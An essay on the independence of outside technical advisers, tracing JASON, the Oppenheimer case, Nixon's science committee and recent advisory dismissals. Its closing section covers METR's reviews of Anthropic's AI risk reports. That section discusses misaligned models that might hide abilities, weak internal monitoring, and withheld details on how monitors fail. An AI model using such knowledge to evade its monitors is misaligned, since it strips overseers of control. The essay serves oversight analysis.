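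In The Tech's *Lincoln Lab Not Guilty of Fraud, DoD Says* (2007), Postol said that the Pentagon's investigation had basically verified all his allegations and then somehow concluded that there was no misconduct. Ming-Jer Tsai, one of the two Lincoln authors, was relieved, and said the affair had been an unnecessary burden on him and his family. Godfrey criticised MIT for not keeping its inquiry confidential and the Pentagon for starting far too late. Physics Today's *MIT Panel Says Pentagon, Not University, Caused Delay in Investigating Research-Fraud Allegations* (2006) had earlier reported that an internal MIT review blamed the government for most of the delay.

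The evidence does not show that the team lied, so Godfrey's verdict on that seems fair. But he was not asked whether TRW had misled the government, or whether its software could tell warheads from decoys. Nearly ten years after the test, no independent group had publicly reworked the raw data to check TRW's claim. Even if every member was honest, the team showed two signs of capture. It had known about serious faults in the sensor and left them out, and it had not started from the data that might have exposed an error.

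### A barrier instead of bombing

JASON's work on Vietnam in 1966 is a different case, because its members had chosen to help and were not trying to please a customer. That January, Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, suggested a 160-mile barrier of minefields, barbed wire and ditches across Vietnam and Laos. Correll explains in *Igloo White* that Fisher thought the United States could stop bombing North Vietnam if a barrier kept the North's soldiers and supplies out of the South. JASON's members had a similar hope. Deitchman recalled that the seemingly endless bombing troubled them and that they wanted to help the country find a way out.

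The scientists were frank with McNamara, the defence secretary, about the bombing of North Vietnam. *Science Against the People* (Brown, Brown and colleagues, 1972), a protest booklet, reprints parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the war that had leaked the year before. According to these extracts, the scientists reported that the bombing "had had no measurable direct effect" on North Vietnam's ability to support the fighting at its current level, and thought that heavier bombing was unlikely to stop infiltration. This challenged official policy, although McNamara already had doubts.

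The Pentagon's historians thought that the scientists had condemned the bombing so strongly that they were under some obligation to suggest an alternative. The scientists chose the one McNamara had asked them to study. In *Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier* (1966), Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues admitted that the idea was not new. Part of what they had added was, in their words, "to start with the idea that this could be done".

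Their barrier had one part against people on foot and another against trucks. In the first, aircraft would keep a strip of about 100 by 5 kilometres covered with small mines. Microphones would pick up the explosions, patrol aircraft would monitor the microphones around the clock, and other aircraft would attack with cluster bombs. The second part would have a microphone every mile or so along the roads. The designers also considered adding aspirin-sized explosives that would make a loud noise underfoot without injuring anyone who wore shoes.

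Each month the system would need 20 million mines, 10,000 cluster weapons and 1,600 microphones. It would cost about $800 million a year, roughly $8 billion in today's money. The designers assumed that up to 7,000 soldiers a month were coming south, so they planned to drop nearly 3,000 mines for each soldier.

Deitchman and colleagues were open about the difficulties. Their briefings contradicted one another even on whether trucks drove with their lights on. They expected the enemy to find ways around the first version of the barrier within months, after which each side would keep trying to outdo the other. They warned that it would be hard to tell whether the barrier was working. But they responded to these problems by asking for better mines, better intelligence and a task force to develop the system. A reviewer with no stake in the idea might have asked whether the problems were a reason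 to drop it.

Deitchman remembered telling McNamara that the barrier had about a one in twenty chance of success. The written study gives no such figure, and describes the design as a promising foundation for a system that would make large-scale infiltration much harder. If Deitchman's memory is right, McNamara heard a much gloomier forecast than the written one. Even at those odds, the barrier could be worth trying if the alternative was years of useless bombing, but only if it replaced the bombing.

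### What the Pentagon built

McNamara announced the barrier at a press conference on 7 September 1967 (Brush, 1996, *The Story Behind the McNamara Line*). The military eventually dropped about 20,000 sensors along the supply routes through Laos in an operation called Igloo White. Correll writes that the job was harder than JASON had expected because the existing sensors, aircraft equipment and displays all needed more development.

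The sensors had some success. In early 1968 the military used them around the besieged American base at Khe Sanh to find enemy troops and direct fire at them. Deitchman thought they had done a great deal to end the siege, though he had helped design the barrier and carried messages about it to the American commander in Vietnam.

The barrier did not end the bombing. President Johnson stopped bombing North Vietnam in November 1968, mainly to help peace talks, but American aircraft then bombed the routes through Laos much more heavily, using the sensors to help find trucks. In 1972 President Nixon resumed sustained bombing of the North. JASON's design had always depended on air strikes in Laos, so its members could not have been surprised that people would die there. But they had no say in whether the Pentagon used the barrier to replace the bombing or to add to it.

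### The protests of 1972

The Pentagon Papers revealed JASON's part in the Vietnam War, which angered scientists in Europe. Brown and colleagues describe how young French physicists chased Murray Gell-Mann out of the Collège de France in June 1972 when he came to lecture on particle physics. They wanted to ask him about JASON, and he replied, "I am not free to answer." In September, about 300 people at a conference in Trieste denounced five JASON physicists as war criminals. Eugene Wigner, one of the five, told them he took their accusations as compliments.

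Gell-Mann had been one of the barrier's designers. None of the five in Trieste was listed as an author of the study, and one of them, Steven Weinberg, had helped write the study that argued against using nuclear weapons in Vietnam. The protesters held JASON's members responsible for one another's work. This was unfair to some of them, but outsiders had little choice while JASON kept most of its work secret.

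American physicists were less willing to condemn their colleagues. About 60 scientists at a summer school in Italy signed a statement against those who had willingly helped wage the war. When the same statement circulated at a conference in the United States, only 21 of more than 700 participants signed it, and most of those were European.

Brown and colleagues objected that JASON gave military planning the prestige of academic science while its members kept their public reputations as professors. In their view, by treating the war as a set of technical problems, JASON's members helped the government carry out decisions that neither the public nor Congress had approved. The booklet also argued that the automated battlefield made it easier to continue the war, because it reduced American casualties without reducing the destruction in Indochina.

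The argument about casualties is the stronger one. The designers hoped to reduce the fighting and the American losses, and a country can more easily keep a war going when it loses fewer of its own soldiers. The argument about prestige needs some qualification, because only McNamara and two other officials received the 1966 report, so it could not have done much to win public support for the barrier. It did matter inside the government, according to the Pentagon's historians, who credited it with a powerful and perhaps decisive influence on McNamara. They also noted that these distinguished scientists were not known as academic critics of the war.

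JASON's members had a better reply than Wigner's. They argued in the barrier study that slowing infiltration would reduce the fighting and make the war less likely to spread, and they placed the barrier in thinly populated country. If they had refused to help, McNamara would have been left with the bombing and with advisers who believed in it. This is a serious defence of their decision to take part. It is less convincing as a defence of the study as purely technical, because the barrier's main benefit depended on a political decision to stop the bombing.

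Not all of the barrier's designers came to support the Pentagon. In 1969 Henry Kendall, who also co-wrote the study, helped found the Union of Concerned Scientists, one of the Pentagon's most persistent critics.

### JASON as an inventor

JASON designed other things for its sponsors besides the barrier. In 1982 the physicist William Happer proposed what became the sodium laser guide star. Turbulent air blurs a telescope's view of space and spreads out laser beams fired from the ground, and the Pentagon wanted to solve both problems. A telescope can correct for turbulence by changing the shape of a flexible mirror many times a second, but it needs a bright star near its target to measure the distortion, and often there isn't one. Happer suggested creating an artificial star by shining a laser at a layer of sodium atoms about 90 kilometres up to make them glow.

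The idea worked. The government kept its research on these artificial stars secret until 1991, although two French astronomers had published a similar proposal in 1985. Claire Max, another JASON member, later helped astronomers adopt the technique, and many large telescopes now use it.

Sponsors gain a great deal from advisers who can invent as well as criticise. But inventors want their ideas built and are poor judges of whether those ideas deserve more money. This mattered less for the guide star than for the barrier. Astronomers could see whether the guide star made their pictures sharper, while the barrier's own designers expected its effects to be hard to measure. If a company asks outside experts to design safeguards for a secret AI model, it should get someone else to decide whether the safeguards work.

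### Pay, access and the wish to be asked again

Money probably puts more pressure on institutions than on individual advisers. JASON's professors have other incomes, but MIT's Lincoln Laboratory would have struggled to survive without the Pentagon, and its staff knew who paid for their work. Yet MIT spent nearly three years pressing the Pentagon to allow an investigation of the laboratory. Postol still accused MIT, in The Tech (2008), of working against the nation's interest on behalf of the Missile Defense Agency. He had a point that MIT could not oversee secret research if the customer controlled the evidence, but MIT's appeals do not look like the conduct of an institution that simply served its funder.

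Access is harder to replace than money, because another customer can pay for a study but only the agency that holds the secrets can share them. A reviewer who offends that agency may lose the chance to work on problems that few other scientists see. Secrecy also stops reviewers from defending a harsh report in public, as Gell-Mann's answer in Paris illustrates, so it is hard for them to build a reputation for toughness with anyone but their sponsors.

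The wish to be asked again is the hardest of these pressures to detect. Everyone Godfrey interviewed at Lincoln Laboratory said nobody had pressed the authors to reach particular conclusions. That may well be true, but reviewers who expect more work from an agency know what it would like to hear without being told. They can choose the gentler of two accurate sentences, or accept an explanation they might otherwise have checked. JASON's reviewers in 1989 must have had some idea that the missile defence programme wanted their endorsement.

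In 2002 JASON refused to accept DARPA's three candidates for membership, which is still the best evidence that it can resist this pressure. But its members had every reason to stand together over who could join, and it is less clear how often they have risked a contract over what a report said.

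## How governments remove advisers, and JASON's 2019 contract

Officials who dislike an adviser's findings can usually ignore them. Removing the adviser takes more effort but also prevents further reports from them. American governments have removed advisers by withdrawing one person's clearance, abolishing a committee and ending a contract.

### Oppenheimer's clearance

After the Second World War, a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ran the American nuclear programme. The president appointed nine outsiders to its General Advisory Committee. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the committee.

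The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. That October the committee considered whether the United States should make an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. All eight members who attended advised against it, although they put the chance of success within five years at better than even. Six of them wrote that the bomb might become a weapon of genocide and that the country should never produce it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it an evil thing and wanted the United States to invite other countries to join in renouncing it.

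This went well beyond the technical advice that JASON mostly sticks to. Supporters of the bomb could suspect that the advisers doubted the design because of their moral objections.

President Truman ordered the work to continue in January 1950, and designers found a workable approach the following year. Truman left the committee in place. Oppenheimer stepped down when his term ended in 1952, but he kept his clearance and stayed on as a consultant.

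Oppenheimer's position weakened in 1953, when Lewis Strauss became the commission's chairman. Strauss had pressed for the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and had quarrelled with him over other matters. That November William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was more probably than not a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secrets, and in December the commission sent him a list of charges. Most concerned his past associations with Communists and a false story he had told security officers in 1943, but one concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

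A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. Rabi, who now chaired the advisory committee, told the board that if the commission did not want Oppenheimer's advice, it could simply stop consulting him. Oppenheimer's contract was about to run out. Letting it lapse would have left his reputation intact, and other officials could still have asked for his opinion. The commission instead withdrew his clearance, which publicly marked him as a security risk.

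The board found unanimously that Oppenheimer was loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed by four to one on 29 June, a day before his contract expired.

It is hard to say how much Oppenheimer's advice counted against him. The commission's majority based its decision on his character and associations and denied relying on his views about the hydrogen bomb. But the board's majority had earlier written that his conduct over the bomb was disturbing enough to raise doubts about employing him in future. Oppenheimer had also given his opponents real grounds, since he admitted inventing the story he told in 1943. Rabi, who had condemned the bomb at least as strongly, kept both his clearance and his post. The government probably could not have removed Oppenheimer in this way if his past had been cleaner.

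The procedure was unfair. The FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed reports of them to Strauss. The commission's lawyer could use secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see.

In December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, whose department had inherited the commission's powers, vacated the 1954 decision. She found that the commission had broken its own rules. She also wrote that, on the historical evidence, its leaders had cared less about protecting secrets than about discrediting Oppenheimer in public debates over nuclear weapons. She did not rule on whether he should have had a clearance. Oppenheimer had died in 1967, so her decision came too late to help him or anyone who might have wanted his advice.

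Advisers who lose a clearance today still have few remedies. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. An agency may have to give reasons and allow an internal appeal, but an adviser will find it very hard to get an outside body to rule that the agency was wrong.

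### Nixon's science committee

President Eisenhower set up the President's Science Advisory Committee in the White House in 1957, after Sputnik. The president appointed its members, who worked part-time and kept their outside jobs. Under President Nixon, the members included Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had designed the first hydrogen bomb test device and also belonged to JASON.

In 1969 the White House science office asked Garwin to lead a review of the supersonic transport, an airliner that Boeing was developing with federal money. His panel recommended that the government stop paying for it. The administration kept the report private and went on asking Congress for funds.

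Garwin then testified to Congress against the aircraft in 1970, since he thought that advising the president in private did not take away his right to speak as a citizen. He relied on public information and did not disclose the panel's report. The White House could reasonably disagree, because a president who expects his advisers to campaign against his decisions will be more reluctant to confide in them. But Congress was voting on the aircraft while the administration withheld the best technical review of it.

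When Congress cut off the money in March 1971, it had heard Garwin's testimony but did not have his panel's report. The report became public only later that year, after citizens sued for it and an appeals court ruled that the science office was subject to the Freedom of Information Act.

The other quarrel was over missile defence. In March 1968 Garwin and the physicist Hans Bethe explained in *Scientific American* how decoys and other cheap countermeasures could defeat the system President Johnson was planning. Nixon reworked that system and asked Congress to fund it. Several former members of the science committee opposed it at Senate hearings in 1969.

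After winning re-election in 1972, Nixon asked his appointees to offer their resignations. In January 1973 he accepted the science committee members' resignations and named no replacements. He also sent Congress a plan to abolish the White House science office and give its duties to the head of the National Science Foundation.

Former advisers and historians have often explained this as revenge for Garwin's testimony and for the scientists' opposition to missile defence. Nixon told Congress instead that he wanted a smaller presidential staff and that the departments had become better at handling science themselves. The same plan abolished an emergency-planning office and a council on space, neither of which had embarrassed him as the scientists had, so the official reason was not simply invented. More than two years had also passed since Garwin's testimony, which weakens the case for revenge.

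Nixon's aides resented the scientists, which probably made the committee easy to cut. The evidence that resentment was the deciding reason is mainly recollections and timing. Nixon did not have to give a reason, because the committee existed only as long as a president wanted it. In 1976 Congress passed a law creating a new White House science office that a president could not abolish alone.

Unlike Oppenheimer, Garwin kept advising the government. In 1980 he served on the White House panel that examined the flash over the South Atlantic. Nixon had removed a whole committee at once, but without accusing any member of anything, and they could still work for any other official who wanted them.

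### The cancelled competition of 2019

The president does not appoint JASON's members, and few of them need the pay. But they can read secret documents only with an agency's help, and that help depends on a contract.

In 2019 the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, then Mike Griffin, had a five-year contract with MITRE to run JASON. An official told Aftergood that any agency that wanted a study could place its task order on this contract instead of negotiating its own.

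This was convenient for the agencies, but it made them all depend on one office. If the standing contract lapsed, they had no contract under which to order work, even if they had the money and an urgent question. According to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026), JASON's manager must look after members' clearances, control classified documents and run a secure facility for the most sensitive material. An agency dealing with JASON on its own would need to arrange all of this first.

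JASON's contract was due to expire on 31 March 2019. The Pentagon had started a competition for a new contract in November 2018, asked for bids and planned to announce the winner in mid-March. On 28 March it cancelled the competition. It offered to pay for a single study, under a contract that other agencies could not use.

A separate order, which paid MITRE to manage JASON's meetings and studies, would run out on 30 April. MITRE told Defense One that it was ending its support for JASON, as the Pentagon's letter instructed (*The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program*). That left JASON about a month to find another sponsor.

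The public learned of the decision on 9 April. At a hearing of the House subcommittee he chaired, Representative Jim Cooper asked Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, the head of the nuclear weapons agency NNSA, whether she knew the Pentagon had "summarily terminated" the contract. She replied that she knew something was happening and had asked her staff to find out more. Twelve days after the decision, she knew strikingly little for the head of an agency that was one of JASON's main customers and had studies under way or planned.

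The Pentagon objected to Cooper's wording. Its spokeswoman, Heather Babb, told Defense One that the research office had not terminated its contract with MITRE, which was true because the contract had expired. But she confirmed that the office would have no contract for JASON after 30 April. A person familiar with the programme said it could not run on one study a year because it was set up for 10 to 15.

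On 25 April, five days before the deadline, NNSA offered JASON a temporary contract. Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019) described the offer as similar to the Pentagon's old contract except in length, but the final version was narrower. According to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019), NNSA awarded MITRE an eight-month, $5 million contract in early June that covered only NNSA's own three studies, on cyber security, the detection of nuclear explosions at high altitude, and the ageing of plutonium pits. The contract arrived just in time for the summer session, but other agencies still had no standing contract to use.

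The rescue made JASON depend on an agency with a large interest in the pit study, which led to the November 2019 letter.

On 3 May, 28 lawmakers wrote to the acting defence secretary, Patrick Shanahan, seeking a more lasting arrangement for JASON. *Gang of Lawmakers Seeks Answers on JASON Transfer to NNSA* (Leone, 2019) described the group as mostly Democratic, though it included Chuck Fleischmann, a Tennessee Republican with a nuclear weapons plant in his district. The lawmakers asked whether the pit study would finish on time, but set no deadline for a reply. The Federation of American Scientists quotes their warning that the cancellation could deprive several agencies of "sober and sound advice". The lawmakers suggested three possible homes for JASON: the research office, NNSA, or another Pentagon office such as Acquisition and Sustainment, which oversees how weapons are bought and maintained.

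### Did the cancellation make economic sense?

The Pentagon said in its letter of 28 March that the research office now needed only one study, so a new standing contract "does not make economic sense at this time". Babb said the department remained committed to independent technical advice and wanted full value for taxpayers' money.

JASON was cheap by the Pentagon's standards. POGO put the total cost of its studies at about $7 million a year, and other agencies paid for some of them. That total was less than a hundredth of one per cent of the Pentagon's request for research and engineering that year, which Defense One put at $104 billion, an increase of $9 billion.

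But the Pentagon's reason is better than this comparison makes it look, because much of JASON's cost, such as secure rooms and staff, does not depend on how many studies it does. If these fixed costs are F a year, each study adds v, and JASON does n studies a year, the average cost of a study is F/n + v.

Congress later provided $3 million for a year of overhead. Suppose overhead was also $3 million in 2019, and the other $4 million paid for 13 studies at about $300,000 each. Including overhead, the average study then cost roughly $540,000. If JASON had done only one study, it would have cost $3.3 million. NNSA's contract fits this pattern, at $5 million for three studies, or nearly $1.7 million each.

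An office that wanted only one study therefore had a fair reason not to pay for all of JASON. The saving made much less sense for the government as a whole, because other agencies would lose about a dozen studies they wanted. The Pentagon could have asked those agencies to share the overhead. Gordon-Hagerty's answer to Cooper suggests that the Pentagon had not seriously discussed the matter with NNSA, at least.

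The explanation also leaves out why the office's needs had changed. In November 2018 it had planned for several studies a year for five years, but by the end of March 2019 it wanted one study. The research office refused to discuss the decision with Aftergood, and the official who had explained the contract to him did not know the reason.

Aftergood speculated to Physics World that JASON's disagreement with government policies had played a part in the cancellation. This is possible but unproved, since he did not identify a study that had caused offence and much of JASON's work is secret. JASON's report on Brilliant Pebbles was fairly favourable, and no public evidence connects it to the cancellation, so there is little reason to suspect that it left a grudge with Griffin, who had been a senior technology official in the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization.

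Aftergood also saw the cancellation as part of a wider effort to limit independent scientific advice, and noted that the Navy had recently ended its long-standing research advisory committee. In June 2019 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate a third of the advisory committees not required by law. The order fits the pattern Aftergood described, but it came after the cancellation and applied to committees under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which do not include JASON.

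The research office may have cancelled the contract because it did not find JASON very useful. A former intelligence official who spoke to Defense News had come across only one JASON study in more than a decade of work, and thought its findings "didn't really represent reality". The official saw no sinister motive in the cancellation. This is one anonymous person's view of one study. But Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former Pentagon official who thought it a problem to cut the government off from such expertise, also wanted to know who had used JASON's work and whether policymakers could understand it. JASON would have had difficulty answering her because it does not track its reports.

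Gordon-Hagerty, who had used JASON's reports, praised them and its members' knowledge of her programmes, but the office that housed JASON apparently did not value it highly. Indifference explains the known facts as well as hostility does, and may be the more common danger to an advisory group. JASON refused DARPA's candidates in 2002 knowing that it might lose its contract, but in 2019 nobody offered it such a choice.

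### The contract since 2020

In the defence act for 2020, Congress directed the Pentagon to engage JASON "on an ongoing basis". The subjects it listed included ways to defeat existential threats and threats that technology makes worse.

The Pentagon was slow to follow Congress's instruction to engage JASON. According to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year*, NNSA had to extend its temporary contract in early 2020, for up to a year, while the Pentagon worked to restore the old arrangement. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Pentagon then requested no money for JASON in the 2021 budget, despite the instruction. The House added the $3 million for overhead itself. Without money for secure rooms, the instruction would have had little effect.

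Other agencies still found ways to use JASON in the meantime. In autumn 2020 it produced unclassified reports for the National Science Foundation on how large groups of satellites interfere with astronomy, and for the Census Bureau on how to analyse business data without exposing it.

In November 2020 the Pentagon confirmed it would hold a new competition to manage JASON. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon’s Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition* estimated the contract's value at about $50 million. Only non-profits and federally funded research centres could compete, and the winner would need a facility cleared for top-secret work. On 4 January 2021, four days before proposals were due, the Pentagon was still revising its draft terms and warned bidders that the deadline would very probably slip (SAM Daily, 2021).

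MITRE, the only bidder, won the contract. The official announcement, which Defense Daily reprinted, listed a ceiling of $46,980,753 and an expected completion date of 30 September 2026. The ceiling limited what agencies could order, and the contract itself provided no money. Congress had kept JASON going for longer, but JASON still had to attract sponsors every year.

Federal Compass' *Program Management and Logistic Support to the JASON Program* lists a first order under this contract of $30.7 million in April 2021, which other records describe as programme management. That is two-thirds of the $46 million that the government had committed under the contract by 2026. The next 19 orders, up to July 2022, totalled about $5.5 million. They ranged from $30,000 to $679,000, and the most common size was about $205,000.

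Some of the management money may go to members' fees, so it may not all be overhead. But an agency can apparently buy a study for a few hundred thousand dollars only because someone else has paid several million to keep JASON running, so whoever pays for management has far more power over JASON than a sponsor that only buys studies.

By early 2026, orders had nearly reached the contract's ceiling. HigherGov lists $52.3 million in orders, but that seems to include a new $7.0 million management order, without which the total would be about $45 million, just under the ceiling. This time, the Pentagon acted to keep JASON going. On 10 March it published a notice, reproduced in GovContractFinder's *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program* (2026), that it had found it necessary to raise the ceiling. It also moved the last date for placing new orders from 31 March to 27 August.

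In May it began looking for an organisation to manage JASON after that date. HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete* shows that it planned to consider only federally funded research centres and university-affiliated research centres (university laboratories with long-term Pentagon contracts), saying that the research had to be unbiased. The restriction keeps out firms that sell weapons, but it also excludes ordinary non-profits, which could compete in 2021. Only MITRE bid then, so the Pentagon may again have little choice. JASON's members can refuse candidates for membership, but they cannot easily replace the only organisation willing to run their secure facility.

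The last day for new orders under the contract was 27 August 2026, but work that agencies had already ordered could continue, so JASON did not have to close then. The $7.0 million management order in HigherGov runs from 1 March 2026 to 28 February 2027, which gave MITRE a contract to support JASON through the autumn and winter. The contract records from the first half of 2026 show no successor to MITRE and no extension beyond August. Unless the Pentagon has since arranged either, agencies have no standing contract for ordering studies for the summer of 2027.

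The records also differ on which Pentagon office is now responsible for JASON. The 2021 announcement and Federal Compass both name Acquisition and Sustainment, one of the offices the lawmakers had suggested in 2019. HigherGov names Research and Engineering, the office that had tried to drop JASON, for both the contract and the 2026 management order.

The official announcement is the better evidence. HigherGov's entry for the contract also lists the funding office as "AT & L", a department that the Pentagon split in 2018 into the two offices in question, so HigherGov may have matched an old code to the wrong successor. Acquisition and Sustainment therefore remains the more likely home, though a transfer after the 2021 announcement is possible. Washington Headquarters Services is handling the search for a new manager, but it buys for many parts of the Pentagon, so its involvement does not settle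 the question.

### Dismissals since 2025

JASON has survived while the government has removed many other advisers. Riddle (2026), in *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards*, reported that the Trump administration had eliminated or frozen dozens of panels of independent advisers. A month later, Riddle (2026), in *The U.S. relied on these science advisers*, reported that hundreds of experts had been dismissed since Trump took office. Most of these panels did unclassified work on science and health, for which few members would have needed a clearance.

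The government ended some panels outright. Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) describes a federal committee on long COVID, which Netia McCray joined in 2025 after having the disease since early in the pandemic. In February of that year, Trump signed an executive order directing the health secretary to terminate the committee and several other bodies. The order's stated purpose was to reduce waste and the federal bureaucracy.

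The government has merged other panels. In 2025 the Energy Department replaced six science committees, each devoted to a field such as high-energy physics, with a single committee of 22 members. Zhang (2026), in *DOE Science Committee Draws Concerns Over Limited Expertise*, found that only eight of the 22 had served on the old committees, and none of those eight came from the committees for nuclear science or for biological and environmental research. Groups of six to eight members write the reports, and former advisers fear that these groups know too little about each field to plan its future. A single committee may be better at comparing the claims of different fields, which the six had little reason to do, but it is less likely to include someone who can spot a mistake in a specialised plan. NASA has also combined its advisory committees into one, according to Physics Today's *FYI science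 policy briefs*.

The Pentagon also complained of overlap when it merged the Defense Science Board with another board. Such complaints are sometimes justified, because there are many advisory committees and some do little. But a merger also ends every existing appointment, so officials can drop troublesome members without having to name them.

In the spring of 2026 the administration went further and dismissed the entire National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation. Congress created the board by law, so the president could remove its members but not abolish it. Truthout's *Trump’s Attack on Science Escalates With Firing of Entire National Science Board* reports that the foundation was due to publish a report in early May on how American research cuts were helping China get ahead. The timing gives critics reason to suspect a connection, but it does not show that the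 report caused the dismissals. The administration had been trying since the previous year to cut the foundation's budget by more than half, and might have wanted a different board anyway.

The White House gave a constitutional reason, according to Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*. A spokesperson said the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) had raised questions about the board, because the Senate does not confirm its members. The spokesperson said the administration wanted to change the law so the board could do its job as Congress had intended.

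That argument has some merit, because the Constitution requires Senate confirmation for the most senior federal officers, and the board has real authority over the foundation in addition to its advisory role. But *Arthrex* concerned patent judges whose decisions no superior could review, and the Court left the judges in place and let the head of the patent office review their decisions. The administration could have kept the board's members in their posts while asking Congress to amend the law. The argument would be even weaker against people who only give advice, such as JASON's members, because they exercise no government power.

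Kristie Ellickson of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has tracked the treatment of science committees since 2018, told Physics Today that the closures, delays and limits on who may take part all aim to silence independent advice. The administration's various reasons for these actions do not prove her right. It has mostly removed advisers chosen by earlier officials, and it has kept appointing its own, as it did for the Air Force's science board.

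Carrie Wolinetz, who used to run several advisory panels, told Scientific American that having fewer of them makes the whole government less transparent. Her point applies best to panels that met in public. The public usually hears little from a panel that reviews secret programmes, and may not notice for some time that it has gone. The Pentagon's letter about JASON went unreported for 12 days in 2019, until Cooper asked about it.

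## Who outside the developers reviews unreleased AI now

AI companies can show their secrets to outsiders without asking a government to clear anyone. For example, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, assess the risks from AI agents that they use internally, in a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR has since reviewed Anthropic's work several more times, on terms that have kept changing.

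### METR's October review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explains why the company thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the part on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong abilities they could hide, that severe and undetected misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit most of the harm if a model misbehaved. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company rated the risk as low, up from very low in February. It also disclosed an internal system called Model 2 that it has no plans to release.

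METR published its review of this part on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

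Limited ability becomes less reassuring as models improve. Anthropic's report covered the period up to 15 July, so the company had had three more months to build stronger models by the time the review appeared.

METR worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since a detailed account of how a monitor fails could help someone evade it. But the omission left public readers with too high an opinion of the monitoring, and they found out only because an outsider had read both versions.

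METR's information was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. They could find weaknesses in the report but could not look for problems that Anthropic had missed or left out. JASON had a similar difficulty when it reviewed plutonium research using the weapons laboratories' own data.

Anthropic engaged METR and wrote the document under review, so it had a large say in who did the review and what question it addressed. It could also veto the review or redact any part of it. METR disclosed these terms and stated that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that no conclusion had changed while the company checked the text. But if Anthropic had vetoed the review, the public might never have heard of it. Published reviews written under a veto may therefore be more favorable, on average, than all reviews written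 under one, including any that were vetoed.

Money is less of a worry, since METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release under an unpaid agreement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR also took no payment for a longer study at Anthropic that autumn. METR did accept free tokens, the units in which companies meter model use, and used most of them to analyse data. Unlike JASON, whose sponsors pay for and own its reports, METR works unpaid and publishes under its own name.

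The Opus 5.5 test shows how little access a "pre-release evaluation" can involve. METR could use the model for ten business days, through the interface that customers' software uses. It tested how much the model might speed up AI research but did not assess whether the model was aligned. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the text that appeared in Anthropic's documentation.

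People can also easily misunderstand what a review covers. According to The Next Web, the most serious matter in the August report was in a part about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had introduced filters in May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone build such weapons, but until April 2026 it did not run them on contractors' chats, which numbered about 133 million. METR's published reviews of the August report cover misalignment and automated research, but someone who heard only that METR had reviewed the report might assume it had also examined the weapons filters.

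### How critical METR has been

METR has repeatedly accepted Anthropic's conclusions while criticizing the case for them. In May 2026, it reviewed the part of an earlier Anthropic risk report about AI automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had surveyed people about how they used its model and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

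METR wrote that, on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. Anthropic planned to correct the report, so METR wrote a second review that accounted for the expected changes. But it advised readers to use the original review, which covered the report as METR first received it. That advice was useful because a company that corrects its report after a private review could otherwise appear to have got everything right the first time.

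Reviewers who depended heavily on Anthropic's goodwill would probably have mentioned the miscounted answer only in private. METR passed a fairly demanding test of independence by publishing findings the company would not have wanted. The hardest test would be reporting that a model was too dangerous to use, because Anthropic would have much more to lose, and none of these reviews reached that conclusion. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company had filed for a public share offering by late October.

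### Working inside Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team's six members had company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The company gave up its veto over the publication of the team's risk analysis. Jurkovic and colleagues had started their review before this announcement and did not have the new access.

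Anthropic gave up the veto but kept the right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studies how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on it between 12 August and 29 October. That is about six person-months, somewhat more than the rough average for a JASON report. METR interviewed about 15 staff members and examined internal data on computing power, headcount, test scores and the use of AI.

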